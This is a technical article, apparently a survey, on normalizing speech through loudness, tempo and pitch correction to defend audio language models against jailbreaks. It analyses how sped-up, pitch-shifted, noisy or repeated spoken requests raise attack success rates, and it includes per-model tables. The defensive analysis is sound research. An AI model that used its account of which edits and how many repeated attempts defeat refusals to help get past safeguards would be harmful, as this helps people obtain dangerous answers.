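# Normalizing spoken input by resampling, denoising and pitch correction as a defense against jailbreaks

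## Spoken requests, refusals and the idea of a standard input

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input without relying on a written transcript. Voice assistants built on such models can respond to tone and emphasis as well as words, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that draws a harmful answer despite that training. An attacker can change only the wording of a typed request, but can also change the sound of a spoken one while keeping its words, by speeding up the recording, raising its pitch, adding noise, or adding a faint pattern computed to mislead the model. Normalization is a proposed defense that processes incoming sound so that different versions of one sentence reach the model in a single standard form. The same processing can be applied before a safety check, a separate classifier that decides whether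 to allow a request or an answer.

### From the microphone to the answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the strength of the sound at one instant, and the sampling rate is the number of samples per second. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* describes how an application sends these samples to the model without a speech-to-text step, using either WebRTC, a standard for live media in browsers, or a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. OpenAI accepts audio at 24,000 samples per second (24 kHz) or in the G.711 formats used by telephone networks. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* lists 16 kHz as the native input rate of its voice models. The service converts audio sent at other rates and supplies a transcript only if the developer asks for one.

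That conversion is called resampling. Software takes one list of samples and computes the list that a different sampling rate would have produced. This leaves speed and pitch unchanged. They change only if software reads the samples at a different rate from the one at which they were recorded, like a tape played too fast. A 16 kHz signal can carry frequencies only up to 8 kHz, half its sampling rate, so this stage removes everything higher. Some services also offer a filter at this stage. OpenAI's *server events* reference describes optional noise reduction, with a strength between 0 and 1, that acts before the model receives the audio. Its stated purposes are better detection of when someone is speaking and better perception of the speech, not safety.

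The next step is to compute the mel spectrogram, a plot of the sound's energy over time and frequency. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) gives typical settings. Software cuts the 16 kHz signal into 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, measures the energy of each window in 128 frequency bands, and stores the logarithm of each energy. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes the same front end.

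Ordinary changes to a recording alter its log spectrogram in recognizable ways. Doubling the volume adds the same constant to every cell, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Faster speech compresses the spectrogram along the time axis. A higher voice moves energy to higher frequencies, and noise fills in cells that were nearly empty. All of these changes alter the numbers that go into the model without changing the words.

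*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2026) divides the rest of the system into an acoustic encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder is a neural network that turns the spectrogram into a shorter series of vectors, 25 per second in HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni. The projector converts these into the kind of vector that the language model otherwise gets from typed text. At that rate, a six-second request becomes 150 vectors and the same request at one and a half times the speed becomes 100, so the language model has to extract the same meaning from either sequence.

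Other designs turn the sound into discrete codes from a fixed set. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a neural audio codec (a trained network that compresses sound into a compact code and rebuilds it) emits 40 codes per second, each with 4,096 possible values. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines the two approaches by producing 20 codes for each of 25 frames per second, which another network then merges into 6.25 vectors per second. Luo and colleagues see a trade-off, because discrete codes may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, but continuous vectors that keep those cues also give an attacker more to exploit.

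In the older arrangement, a speech recognizer transcribes the request and a text-only language model answers it, so a fast speaker and a slow one produce the same input as long as the recognizer gets the words right. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, a benchmark of edited harmful requests, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) regard language models that process audio directly as both more capable and more exposed, because tone, speed and background sound all reach the model.

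The two arrangements may differ less than this suggests. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio language models with transcribe-then-answer pipelines that used the same underlying language model. When sorting news stories by topic, a model called Ultravox gave nearly the same answers as its pipeline (agreement of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Qwen2-Audio, a second model, agreed less closely with its pipeline. When Billa erased the text-like information from both models' internal states, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so both seem to form a kind of transcript before answering. Under background chatter as loud as the speech, the stronger reference pipeline lost at most 4.2 points of accuracy, while the audio language models lost up to 12.7. Billa did not test refusals, but the noise result fits the idea that an internal transcript is easier to disturb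 than one from a dedicated recognizer.

### Refusals, and three ways around them

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and it is usually recognizable from the first word. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, report that all 300 stored refusals of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, opened with "I'm". They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, deleted it at different points, and measured how much less the model favored a refusing first word. Deleting it in the middle of the language model cut this preference from 6.85 to about zero, while deleting the matching direction at the projector changed it by 0.013. A direction computed from typed requests worked almost equally well on spoken ones. Refusal of speech therefore seems to depend on the language model already trained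 on text. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that such inherited refusal is fragile because no training on harmful audio has reinforced it. Altered speech produces vectors further from anything the refusal training covered, and the model may then answer. This account is plausible but not firmly demonstrated. Speech alone does not seem to defeat refusal, since Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found that current models refuse plainly spoken harmful requests about as often as typed ones.

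Attackers have three broad ways of getting past a refusal, and a defense that changes only the sound can do much more against some of them than others.

Ordinary edits are changes that anyone with audio software can make without knowing how the model works inside. Cheng and colleagues applied 20 of them to each request: three levels of added volume, two speeds, three patterns of intonation, four shifts of pitch, three background noises, three imitated celebrity accents, and added laughter or screaming. Processing can in principle reverse or reduce most of these. Accent and emotion are harder to undo because they affect every sound in the sentence and no single number describes them. A system would have to regenerate the speech to remove them.

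An optimized perturbation is a sound pattern that an attacker computes against a model. The attacker usually calculates how to change each audio sample slightly to make a compliant answer more likely, applies the changes, and repeats this many times. The result is often hard for people to notice. It depends on fine numerical detail, so filtering, added noise or compression may break it unless the attacker has prepared for that step. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, lists less delicate variants, including separate segments appended to the speech and patterns made to resemble natural background sound. It also lists attacks that alter the encoder's output directly, which processing the sound cannot stop because they bypass it.

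The attacker's remaining option is to change the wording, by setting the request in a story, assigning the model a role, or placing one harmful question among harmless ones. Normalization that works properly preserves the words, so it leaves this kind of attack intact. Across ten open models with no defense, Feng and colleagues got harmful answers to 37.6% of requests framed as fiction, compared with 22.3% of plain requests when they tried up to 20 signal edits of each.

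Some attacks fall into more than one of these categories. Wang and colleagues hid a harmful instruction in a second voice behind a harmless one. The attack consists of words, but software that removes background speech might still delete it. Feng and colleagues' search over speaking styles varied the language as well as the accent, age and emotion of the voice, and correcting pitch or speed does not change the language. Most published measurements of sound processing as a jailbreak defense concern optimized perturbations, so success there is weak evidence that the defense would work on a recording that someone has only sped up.

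### What normalization has to achieve

Write x for a recording of plain speech, e for an edit, and N for the processor. Normalization has two requirements:

Sameness: N(e(x)) ≈ N(x), for every edit e in a chosen set.

Preservation: words(N(x)) ≈ words(x).

Because the right-hand side of the sameness requirement is N(x), not x, the processor only has to produce the same output for the edited and plain versions. This is easier than restoring the original recording. Transcription is an extreme case, since it keeps only the words.

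Without the preservation requirement, a useless processor could satisfy the definition. If N always returned one second of silence, the edited and plain versions would match perfectly, but no request, harmful or harmless, would get an answer. A processor that returns its input unchanged has the opposite problem, since it keeps every word but removes no edits. Useful processors fall between these extremes. The edit also limits how much they can recover, because software can only guess at a word that noise has drowned out.

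Apertus 1.5 contains a small working example. Before encoding, its software scales every recording so that the loudest sample sits at −3 decibels relative to full scale, about 0.71 of the largest value the format can hold:

N(x) = 0.71 · x / max|x|

If a quiet recording has a peak of 0.1 and a copy at five times the volume has a peak of 0.5, scaling both to a peak of 0.71 makes them identical sample for sample. Scaling therefore removes a uniform change in volume exactly, without losing any words. The developers scale the input because the codec was trained on recordings at that level, not to stop jailbreaks. Scaling does not correct changes in speed or pitch. It also fails if the attacker raises the volume of only one word, or amplifies the recording so much that its peaks are cut off.

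The relation "≈" is hard to measure, and comparing waveforms is a poor way to do it. Delaying a recording by a few milliseconds changes almost every sample, though no listener could tell. An optimized perturbation may change each sample very little and still reverse the model's answer. Closeness should therefore be measured in the model's internal representation or, better, in whether it refuses.

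Cheng and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of how three models internally represent edited and plain requests. In all three, recordings grouped by type of edit at the encoder. In Qwen2-Audio, on which edits had little effect, the groups had largely merged by the last layers, which Cheng and colleagues describe as effective normalization inside the model. In the vulnerable SALMONN-7B, the groups stayed apart through the last layers. This pattern would be expected if leftover traces of the edit weaken refusal, but two-dimensional maps of three models cannot establish the cause. The purpose of an external processor would be to remove those traces before the recording reaches the encoder.

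The definition doesn't specify which standard form to use. A processor that turned all speech into a rapid squeak could satisfy both requirements, but it would protect nothing if the model tends to answer harmful requests spoken that way. The standard must be a form of speech in which the model refuses. The definition also leaves out everything a voice conveys besides the words. Wang and colleagues had a child's voice ask how to use a power drill, a request that calls for caution only because of who is asking. A processor that moved every voice to an adult pitch could hide that the speaker is a child and still count as preserving the request.

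### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues put 100 plainly spoken harmful requests to each of ten models and found an average rate of 7.1%. The figure depends on the counting rules. Feng and colleagues used another language model to judge each answer. Cheng and colleagues used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, and also required more than 50 words, so a harmful answer of 40 words can count in one study and not in the other. The number of attempts also matters. If an attacker may try 20 versions of a request and one success is enough, the rate can only rise. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safer to compare a defended model with an undefended one within the same study.

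Benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. In Feng and colleagues' test, the undefended models refused an average of 17.1% of 100 harmless requests. Adding a defensive instruction to the system prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised the benign refusal rate to 46.1%. Reporting only the attack success rate would hide the increase in refusals and would make a processor that outputs silence look like a perfect defense.

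Word error rate measures how well the spoken words are preserved, by dividing the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript by the number of words spoken. If someone says "how do I change a light bulb" and the transcript reads "how do I change the light", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/7, or about 29%. *OmniVinci* reports 1.91% on clean recordings of read speech. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip above 5%, which removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across varieties of Chinese. The rate thus reflects the recognizer's weaknesses as well as the damage to the recording. It also gives every word the same weight, so a missing "not" raises it only as much as a missing "the", even though losing "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

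## How much undoing the edits could recover at best

Suppose a processor met both requirements perfectly. A sped-up or noisy recording would then reach the model as plain speech, and the model would do whatever it does with plain speech. If it refuses the plain request, the processor has recovered a refusal. If it answers the plain request, there was no refusal to recover. The damage that edits do is therefore a ceiling on what undoing them can gain:

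largest possible gain = attack success rate on edited speech − attack success rate on plain speech

Both terms come from tests of undefended models, so the ceiling can be estimated before anyone builds the processor.

The difference is a net figure, because an edit may turn some refusals into harmful answers and some harmful answers into refusals or nonsense. A perfect processor reverses both changes. If an edit gets harmful answers to 12 more requests in every 100 but loses them on 5 others, the attack success rate rises by 7 points. Perfect normalization would lower the rate by only those 7 points, because it would restore the 5 harmful answers as well as the 12 refusals.

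The ceiling also assumes that the model is as safe with the standard form as with the plain recordings in the test, which is only roughly true. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio language models on the same 246 harmful questions in several voices. The average rate of harmful answers was similar for the default synthetic voice (22.1%) and for recordings by six human speakers (21.5%). But Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.3% of questions in the default voice, which was gender-neutral, and to 15.4% in either a male or a female voice. A processor that converted everyone to one standard voice could therefore end up some percentage points above or below the ceiling, depending on the voice its designers chose.

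### One edit at a time

Cheng and colleagues turned 4,700 harmful questions into synthetic speech. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the questions into 2,497 explicit ones and 2,203 implicit ones, whose harmful purpose is less obvious. The researchers applied their 20 edits separately to every question and played each recording once to eight models. A ninth model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, was too expensive to test in full, so they used a sample of 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions.

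The table shows the attack success rate on explicit questions for plain speech and for the single edits that raised and lowered the rate most. Llama Guard 3 judged success, with the 50-word minimum applied.

| Model | Plain speech | Highest with one edit | Lowest with one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | 51.5% (laughter) | 33.9% (steep rising intonation) |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 52.8% (tenfold volume) | 3.8% (gentle rising intonation) |
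| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | 59.9% (machine noise) | 8.4% (1.5 times the speed) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | 26.1% (pitch up 8 semitones) | 10.1% (screaming) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 17.9% (1.5 times the speed) | 9.1% (crowd noise) |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 14.3% (1.5 times the speed) | 0.5% (pitch up 8 semitones) |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | 18.1% (screaming) | 10.4% (machine noise) |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | 9.3% (gentle rising intonation) | 3.2% (1.5 times the speed) |
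| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 2.2% (1.5 times the speed, among others) | 0.3% (laughter or screaming) |

Making part of the recording, typically the first second, ten times louder raised the rate at which SALMONN-7B answered explicit questions from 31.4% to 52.8%. Undoing this edit perfectly could remove the entire 21.4-point increase, but the model would still answer almost a third of the questions, as it does when the recordings are unedited.

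Undoing the edits could recover almost nothing on GPT-4o-Audio. Its 0.7% attack success rate is two questions out of 262, and the worst edits raised that to six. Llama Guard 3 counted the two successes on the plain recordings, but three volunteers who judged the same answers counted five, three and six. The largest effect of any edit on this model is therefore no bigger than the disagreement over what counts as a harmful answer.

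On Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, 19 of the 20 edits lowered the attack success rate. The average across all 20 was 12.7%, compared with 16.8% for plain speech, so a processor that perfectly undid the edits in this test would have raised the rate by about four points.

A designer also cannot assume that an edit affects related models in the same way. The steepest of the three intonation patterns, which raises the pitch by four semitones from each segment of the sentence to the next, lowered SALMONN-7B's rate by 25 points but raised SALMONN-13B's by 11.7. Undoing the edits could recover less on implicit questions, where SALMONN-7B started at 14.3% and no edit added more than 5.9 points.

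The 50-word rule may explain part of the change in either direction. Peng and colleagues noticed that SALMONN often replies with only "Sure" or "Yes, I can help you." Such a reply doesn't count as a success under Cheng and colleagues' rule. An edit that lengthened the model's replies would therefore seem to have overcome a refusal, although the model had never refused.

### Refusing, or failing to understand

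Raising the pitch by 8 semitones lowered SpeechGPT's attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.5%. The shift multiplies every frequency by 2^(8/12), or about 1.59, so a 120 Hz voice moves to about 190 Hz. A processor that corrected the pitch would bring back harmful answers to nearly 14 in every 100 explicit questions.

How much this counts against normalization depends on why the rate fell. If the raised voice made SpeechGPT refuse more readily, correcting the pitch would remove a real protection. But if the model could no longer make out the words, it would have failed on harmless questions too. In that case there was no protection to lose, and any correction that let the model answer harmless questions again would also bring back the harmful answers.

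The second explanation looks more likely. Almost every edit lowered SpeechGPT's rate, and the largest changes of pitch and intonation lowered it most, as one would expect if the model struggles with unusual speech. When Peng and colleagues tried a well-known role-playing jailbreak on the same model, it produced harmful answers to 69.9% of requests when the jailbreak was typed and 1.2% when a synthetic voice read it out. They attribute SpeechGPT's lower rates on speech to its relatively poor performance with audio.

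The same effect is clearer at extreme speeds. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) played harmful requests to three models at speeds from a quarter of normal to four times normal. Above triple speed, the attack success rate dropped nearly to zero for all three. They attributed this to the speech being too fast to understand, so the drop doesn't count as a safety improvement.

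Still, an attack success rate alone cannot separate a refusal from a muddled reply. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count outright refusals and also ask harmless questions in the same altered voice. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem when they built the set of edited requests for *Audio Jailbreak*. They transcribed recordings edited to different strengths, scored how close each transcript stayed to the original meaning, and had people judge where the meaning was lost. They kept their edits below that point because, without such a limit, one can't tell whether an answer reveals a weakness in the model or just results from a damaged question.

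Feng and colleagues also checked their edited recordings with a speech recognizer, Whisper, and regenerated the source recording if any edited copy had a word error rate above 25%. In a sample of 160, the average rate was 1.9%. Both checks show that a person or a good recognizer can still make out the words. A weaker audio language model may fail to recognize them, so neither check shows whether SpeechGPT could.

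When an edit makes some requests unintelligible to the model, the attack success rate also understates the damage to refusals. If an edit makes half of the requests unintelligible and weakens refusal on the other half, the two effects may cancel out, so an unchanged rate does not prove that the edit was harmless.

### Combined edits and repeated attempts

An attacker can combine edits and try many versions of the same question. Cheng and colleagues made 32 versions of each of the 262 explicit questions by combining two speeds, two volume boosts, two kinds of background noise, and four accents or emotions. They counted a question as a success if any of its versions drew a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 13.3% on the plain recordings to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN-7B, and from 0.7% to 8.4% (two questions to 22) for GPT-4o-Audio.

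SpeechGPT's rate also rose, from 12.2% to 42.4%, although almost every individual edit had lowered it. An edit can make a model answer fewer questions overall but still draw answers to a few that the plain recording did not. An attacker who needs only one success per question can collect these extra answers across all the versions.

The Qwen2-Audio result is directly relevant to normalization because the model's own layers group edited and plain recordings together by meaning as early as the eighth layer. This grouping is consistent with the model's resistance to single edits, but it did not stop 32 combinations of edits from more than tripling the attack success rate.

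Cheng and colleagues ran the test because they suspected that varied combinations might overwhelm this internal normalization. Repetition alone could also have produced some of the rise, since they compared 32 edited attempts with a single plain one. Without 32 attempts on the plain recording, it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes. Because every combination included a changed accent or an added emotion, a processor that corrected only speed, volume and noise would not have recovered the whole difference.

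In Peng and colleagues' tests, the most that normalization could recover depended strongly on the number of attempts the attacker had. Peng and colleagues scored answers on a five-point scale and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 3.3% of plain questions. The rate rose to 5.7% when the attacker could choose the best of 18 single edits, and to 65.4% with 600 random combinations made by Hughes and colleagues' method. Perfect normalization could therefore recover at most 2.4 percentage points against the first attacker and 62.1 against the second. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three rates were 5.7%, 9.3% and 97.6%.

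The most that normalization could recover therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. On a well-defended model, it will have little to undo if an evaluation tries each edit only once, but a great deal if the attacker is patient. Peng and colleagues estimated that an attacker typically needs at least 100 seconds per request to succeed on more than 60% of requests, but around 10 seconds to succeed on about 40%.

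All of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since replaced. The scores are better evidence of how the limit on recovery varies than of its current value.

### A newer test and the arithmetic of attempts

In a more recent study, from May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested ten open models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used one synthetic recording and 19 edited versions of it. Each edited version combined random settings of tempo, pitch, loudness, filtering, noise, echo, compression and added silence, drawn from about 56 million possible combinations. The individual changes were milder than in Cheng and colleagues' study. Tempo varied between 0.8 and 1.25 times normal, and pitch by about three semitones either way.

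The 20 edited versions raised the average attack success rate from 7.1% on plain speech to 22.3%. In a separate attack, Feng and colleagues generated 20 spoken versions that differed in voice, accent, emotion or language, and these succeeded on 45.8% of requests.

Is 22.3% a lot for 20 attempts? If every attempt had the same 7.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds would be

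1 − (1 − 0.071)^20 ≈ 0.77

The measured figure is 0.223. About three and a half independent attempts would reach that, so the 20 attempts are far from independent.

Part of the gap comes from pooling ten very different models. Two of them, Fun-Audio-Chat-8B and Qwen3-Omni, answered none of the plain requests, while Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22%. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging gives about 0.51, because extra attempts add little for a model that already fails often and nothing for one whose rate is zero.

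The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between requests. A model that answers a request spoken plainly tends to answer edited versions too, and a request it firmly refuses tends to stay refused. If editing never changed the outcome, 20 attempts would succeed exactly as often as one. The calculation also assumes that an edited attempt is as likely to succeed as a plain one. If edits often lower the chance, as they did for Qwen2-Audio, the total would also be lower.

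A perfect processor would have turned all 20 versions back into the same recording. Feng and colleagues ran the models with greedy decoding, where a model always outputs the most probable next word, so the same recording should produce the same answer each time. Twenty attempts would then succeed no more often than one, and the rate would return to 7.1%. The largest possible reduction is 22.3 − 7.1 = 15.2 percentage points, or about two thirds of the attacker's successes.

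That average describes few of the ten models well. Signal edits added 40 points for Audio Flamingo 3 (from 22% to 62%) but only 1 point for Qwen3-Omni (from 0% to 1%). The ceiling is 11 points or less for five of the models and 18 or more for the other five. A developer would therefore want to measure the ceiling on their own model before adding any processing.

The same subtraction gives 38.7 points for the attack that varied the voice, accent, emotion or language, but a processor that corrects speed, pitch and noise can undo little of that variation.

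All ten models have open weights, and Feng and colleagues caution that commercial voice services, which have their own safety layers, may behave differently. The 15-point estimate applies to open models under mild edits and 20 attempts.

### Random answers lower the ceiling

Testing with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest word, makes normalization look more effective than it is. Many deployed models choose each word at random, favoring the likelier ones, so the same recording can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. An attacker can exploit this by resending the plain recording, which has no edits for normalization to undo.

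Small chances add up quickly. If a model answers a plainly spoken harmful request once in 100 attempts, the attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and an 87% chance in 200. A perfect processor does nothing about this, because the recording was already in standard form. The ceiling for n attempts should therefore compare like with like:

largest possible gain = success rate of n edited attempts − success rate of n plain attempts

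With greedy decoding, the success rate of plain attempts is the same for one attempt as for 20, so subtracting 7.1% was fair in Feng and colleagues' test. With random sampling, that rate grows with every attempt. Some attacks that succeed within 20 edited attempts would also have succeeded within 20 plain ones, and undoing the edits cannot prevent those successes. Subtracting the rate for a single plain attempt would therefore overstate how much undoing the edits could recover. The actual ceiling for these ten models under sampling would have to be measured, because random sampling may also raise the success rate of edited attempts.

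Hughes and colleagues had people record 159 harmful requests, then applied random combinations of six edits: changes to speed, pitch and volume, and added background speech, noise and music. A single edit raised the success rate by about five percentage points at most. They also compared 500 edited attempts with 500 attempts on the unedited recording, sampling the models' answers at random in both cases. The edited attempts succeeded on three times as many requests for GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

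The edits therefore added a good deal to what repetition achieved alone. Repetition without edits still produced a third as many successes as repetition with edits against GPT-4o, and about a fifth as many against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Perfect normalization would not have prevented those successes.

In another of their experiments, they replayed unchanged recordings that had already drawn a harmful answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model gave a harmful answer again only 15% of the time on average, and about 2% of the time for the median recording. Most of these recordings had only raised the chance of a harmful answer somewhat, and the attacker had kept trying until one appeared.

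If every request has some chance of success when spoken plainly, however small, an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds without edits. The most that undoing the edits could recover therefore grows at first with the number of attempts, because edited requests succeed sooner, and then shrinks as plain repetition catches up. Against that attacker, limiting how often someone may resend a refused request would do more than any processing of the sound.

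## Correcting speed, pitch and loudness

Software can correct an ordinary edit without knowing what the edit was. It measures a property of the recording, such as pitch, and adjusts it to a fixed target. Two versions of a sentence that differ only in that property then end up with the same value. How close this comes to the ceilings calculated above depends on how accurate the measurement is and how much of the original sound remains after the edit.

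### Loudness

Loudness is the easiest of these properties to correct. Peak scaling, as in Apertus 1.5, depends on one sample, so a single click can set the gain for a whole request. Broadcasters use a measure closer to what people hear. Their software gives very low frequencies less weight and high ones slightly more, then averages the energy over overlapping blocks of 400 milliseconds. It ignores silent blocks and any that are more than 10 decibels below the average. The unit is LUFS, short for loudness units relative to full scale. One multiplication brings the recording to the target:

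factor = 10^((target − measured loudness)/20)

A recording measured at −35 LUFS needs 12 decibels of gain to reach a target of −23 LUFS, so the software multiplies every sample by about 4.

A single factor cannot correct a change that affects only part of a recording. Cheng and colleagues amplified roughly the first second of each request by up to ten times, or 20 decibels. If a four-second request was evenly loud before the full 20-decibel increase, its last three seconds are now so far below the average that the loudness measurement excludes most of them. The software then turns the whole recording down by about 19 decibels, which leaves the first second about right and the rest far too quiet. Automatic gain control avoids this by calculating a new factor every fraction of a second, but it also amplifies the noise in pauses and evens out the stress a speaker puts on important words.

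Recordings of equal loudness can still get very different answers. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, had a synthetic voice read the same harmful requests in several ways and set every recording to −23 LUFS. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests when the delivery was neutral, 32 when it was fast, 35 when it was angry and 38 when it was panicked. Qian and Li did not test the recordings at their original levels, so the loudness correction may have recovered some refusals, but something other than overall loudness must account for these differences.

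### Speed

Software can speed up a recording in two ways, and each needs its own correction. The simpler way is to resample the recording to fewer samples and play them at the original rate. At 1.5 times the speed, this multiplies every frequency by 1.5, so a 180 Hz voice rises to 270 Hz and a resonance of the mouth at 1,000 Hz moves to 1,500 Hz. *Data Augmentation For Children's Speech Recognition* (2020) describes this as the usual way to vary the speed of training recordings for speech recognizers. The other way changes only the tempo, so the words go by faster at the same pitch. Cheng and colleagues edited speed this way. Slowing one of their faster recordings by resampling would restore its duration but lower every frequency by a third.

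Software estimates speaking rate by counting syllables, either from a recognizer's transcript or from the loudness peaks that vowels produce, and dividing by the duration. Ghai and Sinha (2010), in *Exploring the Effect of Differences in the Acoustic Correlates*, divided by the total length of each recording. That would be risky in a defense, because any silence makes the speech seem slower. If someone appends three seconds of silence to a three-second request with 12 syllables, the measured rate falls from four syllables per second to two, and a processor with a target of four would play the speech at double speed. Feng and colleagues tested edits that included added silence, so a defense should measure only the stretches that contain speech.

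Most software that changes tempo relies on overlap-add. This method cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, fades each one in and out, and adds them back together at a different spacing. To slow speech by a factor of 1.25, it can take frames that start 4 milliseconds apart and place them 5 milliseconds apart. The words take longer, but the sound within each frame keeps its pitch.

The waves in neighboring frames no longer line up. A 200 Hz tone completes a full cycle in 5 milliseconds but only 0.8 of a cycle in 4, so each frame starts a fifth of a cycle out of step with the one before, and the overlapping waves partly cancel. One remedy is to shift each frame slightly to where its waveform best matches the sound already in place.

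The phase vocoder solves the same problem by working on frequencies. A Fourier transform splits each frame into frequencies, each with a strength and a phase (its position in the cycle). The software keeps the strengths and recalculates the phases for the new spacing so that every frequency continues smoothly. In this example, it advances the 200 Hz tone by a full cycle from frame to frame. But abrupt sounds such as "t" and "k" can smear because they depend on many frequencies peaking at the same instant.

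Kathania, Kadiri and colleagues (2021), in *Using Data Augmentation and Time-Scale Modification to Improve ASR of Children's Speech*, used a method that discards the measured phases. It takes starting phases from the part of the new frame that overlaps the finished sound, combines them with the measured strengths, and refines the result over several rounds.

All of these methods stretch every sound by the same factor. This works for a tempo edit, but Ghai and Sinha note that people who talk fast shorten their vowels more than their consonants. Stretching naturally fast speech therefore leaves the vowels too short and the consonants too long.

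The way speech is made faster may affect refusals. Cheng and colleagues found that raising the tempo to 1.5 times normal added only 1.1 percentage points to Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on explicit questions. Qian and Li used a similar increase in speed, from 150 to 235 words per minute, but their fast delivery raised the same model's rate from 4.2% to 33.7%. The two studies used different requests, voices and judging rules, any of which could explain part of the gap. But if the synthetic voice's hurried delivery weakened refusal, slowing the recording down would not fully undo the effect.

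### Pitch

Pitch correction starts by estimating the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. A common method compares the recording with delayed copies of itself and picks the delay that gives the best match. At 16,000 samples per second, a 180 Hz voice repeats about every 89 samples. Software makes an estimate for each short frame that contains a vowel or another voiced sound. In *Fundamental Frequency Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation for Child Speech Recognition*, Yeung, Fan and Alwan (2021) took the median of these estimates so that a few bad frames would not matter.

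Audio software usually expresses a change of pitch in semitones, of which there are 12 in a doubling of frequency. Raising a voice by s semitones multiplies its frequency by

ratio = 2^(s/12)

and moving a measured pitch to a target requires

s = 12 · log₂(target / measured pitch)

Suppose a speaker has a median pitch of 180 Hz and an attacker raises the recording by 4 semitones. This multiplies the pitch by 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, so the edited voice has a median pitch of about 227 Hz. A processor that shifts every voice to a median of 150 Hz lowers the edited recording by 7.2 semitones and the unedited one by 3.2. The difference is the 4 semitones that the attacker added, so the processor removes the edit without needing any information about it.

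The software can lower the pitch without changing the duration by combining the operations described above. A drop of 7.2 semitones corresponds to a frequency ratio of 0.66, so the software first shortens the recording to 66% of its length at constant pitch, then resamples it to play at 66% speed. The resampling restores the original duration and lowers every frequency by about a third.

Resampling also moves the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth whose positions distinguish one vowel from another. Other methods leave the formants in place. Ghai and Sinha used linear prediction to estimate a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then removed the filter's effect from the speech, leaving something close to the pulses of air from the vocal folds. They changed the spacing of the pulses, which sets the pitch, and passed the result through the filter again to restore the formants.

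Keeping the resonances in place sounds more natural, but it can fail the sameness requirement. In the 180 Hz voice, an ordinary pitch edit of 4 semitones raises a vowel resonance from 1,000 Hz to 1,260 Hz. If the processor then lowers pitch and resonances together, the resonance ends at 833 Hz in both the edited and the plain version. If it changes only the pitch, the two versions end at the same pitch, but the resonance stays at 1,260 Hz in the edited version and 1,000 Hz in the plain one.

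Lowering pitch and resonances together can also distort unedited speech. A woman with a pitch of 210 Hz who has edited nothing would have her resonances lowered by 29%, as though her vocal tract were far longer than it is. A processor that estimated pitch and resonances separately and gave each its own target could handle either kind of edit, but the additional estimate may be wrong.

Yeung and colleagues took a middle course, using the pitch to decide how far to move the spectrum. They converted frequencies to the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception, and shifted the whole spectrum by the distance between the speaker's median pitch and 100 Hz:

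normalized frequency = original frequency − (median pitch − 100 Hz), with every term in mels

For a seven-year-old with a pitch of 270 Hz, the shift is about 217 mels, which moves a resonance at 1,000 Hz to about 700 Hz. The software applies the shift while computing the spectrogram, so it avoids the errors that come from generating a new waveform. A developer who uses a model through a web service could not apply the shift this way, because the service accepts only audio.

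### Wrong estimates and lost sound

If the pitch estimate is wrong, the correction can change the voice more than any manipulation it was meant to undo. A wave that repeats every 89 samples also repeats every 178, so estimators sometimes report half the true pitch. If the processor measures the plain 180 Hz voice as 90 Hz, it raises the voice by 8.8 semitones, to 300 Hz, when it should have lowered it by 3.2. Background noise makes such errors more likely, and an estimator may also follow the hum of a machine or a second speaker. Whispering has no vocal fold vibration to measure, and Qian and Li caution that their pitch figures for whispered speech are not stable physiological values. This gap matters because Qwen2-Audio answered 28 of the 95 requests when they were whispered.

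Even a correct estimate cannot restore sound that an edit has pushed above the recording's frequency limit. In a 16 kHz recording, raising the pitch by 8 semitones loses anything originally above about 5 kHz, because it moves past the 8 kHz limit. Lowering the pitch again leaves the range from 5 to 8 kHz empty, which carries much of the energy in sounds like "s". An edit that lowers the pitch does less damage, because everything still fits below the limit.

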